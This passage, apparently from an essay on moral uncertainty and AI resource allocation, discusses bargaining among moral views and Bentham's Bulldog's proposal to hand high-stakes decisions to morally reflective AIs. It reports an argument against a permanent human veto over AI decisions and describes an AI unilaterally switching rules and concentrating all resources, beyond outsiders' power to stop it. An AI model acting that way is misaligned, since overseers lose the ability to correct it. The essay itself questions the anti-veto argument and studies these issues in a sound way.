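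The AI could also change its rule. Newberry and Ord say that maximizing expected moral value has received the most sustained recent support of any existing approach. If the AI found the arguments for it convincing, it could give all its remaining resources to A at once. A population would concentrate its resources in the same way only if nearly all its members changed their minds or lost their property. If the AI's new reasoning was mistaken, outsiders might argue with it but could not stop it.

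A single agent has a strong advantage over a population in dealing with threats. Extortionists gain by making failed talks worse for the other side, but in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model the agent chooses what happens if talks between its moral views fail. This choice can decide the outcome. Suppose a view with 1% credence would lose nothing if talks failed, while failure would be 200 times as bad for the leading view as giving way completely. The bargaining rule then gives the 1% view everything. An AI can prevent this by letting each view keep its own share if talks fail, whereas a population would need laws and a police force to get the same result.

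The agent can also weigh views by the arguments for them, whereas in a population a view's influence depends on how much its supporters own. In the earlier example of factory farming, people who object to it own 3% of a future civilization's resources. An AI that controlled all those resources and gave the objectors' view a 50% credence would allocate half of them according to it. This is an improvement only if the AI judges arguments well. If it doesn't, its error affects how all the resources are used, whereas the objectors in a population would control their 3% regardless of anyone else's judgement.

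Lloyd's rule would also give an uncertain AI a reason to keep investigating. Suppose two views have equal credence, the best compromise scores 900 out of 1,000 on each, and an infallible oracle can reveal which view is true. The owner representing each view is certain that the oracle will endorse it, so both would agree to give up as many as 100 points to consult the oracle. Real powerholders may prefer not to learn which view is true.

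### Proposals for building such an AI

The forum commenter tylermjohn wants a "bargain solver", a technical tool that would work out how an AI should divide resources among a group's members so that each gets as much of what they want as possible. Unlike a simple vote, it would account for how much each person cares about each outcome. Existing democratic approaches have AI systems follow documents written by citizens' assemblies, and tylermjohn objects that these assemblies don't make full use of AI tools.

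The solver would need as input what each person gets if there is no deal. If that reflects present wealth and armies, the bargain will favour whoever could do best without it. If everyone starts with an equal claim, the powerful have a reason to refuse. Animals and future digital minds would be left out unless somebody else cared about them. The tool also offers little to people who want the same scarce resource. For example, tylermjohn wants stars. He guesses that there is about a one in 20 chance of a suitably ideal kind of trade, and he expects to get little of what he wants even then. After a decade in philosophy, he is also pessimistic that deliberation will remove the conflict by making people's values converge.

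Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of building AI systems that serve people with different values instead of one averaged set. Much of it concerns what an AI says, such as whether it sets out several reasonable positions on euthanasia or answers from the perspective its user prefers. An AI could do both well and still spend all its resources on one moral view. To work as a hedge, pluralistic alignment would have to govern how the AI uses resources, and its designers would have to choose which views to include and how much weight to give each.

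The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. People would do this only once they had strong evidence that the AIs were aligned, consistent and good at philosophy, and the AIs had handled less important decisions well. The AIs would follow moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act as a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. Humans could keep the solar system, and the AIs would decide what happens elsewhere.

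In this scheme, dividing resources among moral views is the second-best result. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise among reasonable views would achieve less than 10% of what the best future could, and that a future without moral guidance would achieve less than 10% of that. So the AIs would concentrate everything on one view whenever they became confident that it was true, and the value of the future would depend on whether they were right. People could ask the AIs whether they had found moral truths, but would have to rely on earlier tests of the AIs' philosophical ability to trust the answer. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. But if philosophers share a mistake, they may mark down an AI that has avoided it.

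The parliament would also include views on which other views' ideal futures are bad. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that 50% of people would become total utilitarians after reflection, and 20% would adopt critical-level views, on which an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. The total utilitarians might want enormous numbers of lives barely worth living, which the critical-level group would consider harmful. If each galaxy of such lives is as bad, on the critical-level view, as one of that group's own galaxies is good, a proportional split would give the critical-level view 20 points of good and 50 of harm. By that view's standards, the future would be worse than an empty universe, even though the view holds a fifth of the seats. Its delegates would have to trade some of their own galaxies for higher standards of living in the total utilitarians' galaxies.

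Bentham's Bulldog suggests that, to prevent power grabs, governments could require the leading AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to agree on a plan before it goes ahead. If each of the three AIs would approve a bad plan 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would approve it less than 1% of the time. If they always made the same errors, all three would approve it 20% of the time. Tests suggest that models are becoming more alike.

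Bentham's Bulldog also wants early transfers of power to be reversible, by some legal process that would let humans take control back, but argues against a permanent human veto over individual decisions, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Carlsen's wins show everyone that he is better than a beginner, but ethics has no comparable test, as Bentham's Bulldog partly concedes in discussing how hard moral answers are to verify. The case for letting people correct an AI is strongest where they can't check whether it is right.

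Anthropic's guidance for Claude includes something similar, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval. The company hopes that Claude will act on the true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow any "basin of consensus" that humanity's moral traditions would reach as they developed. Failing both, Claude should follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document, as people committed to them would refine them. The passage identifies the right standard in each case, but it doesn't specify how an AI should act while it is unsure which case it is in. An AI with 60% credence that a universal ethics exists could give that ethics 60% of its resources or all of them, since both are consistent with the passage.
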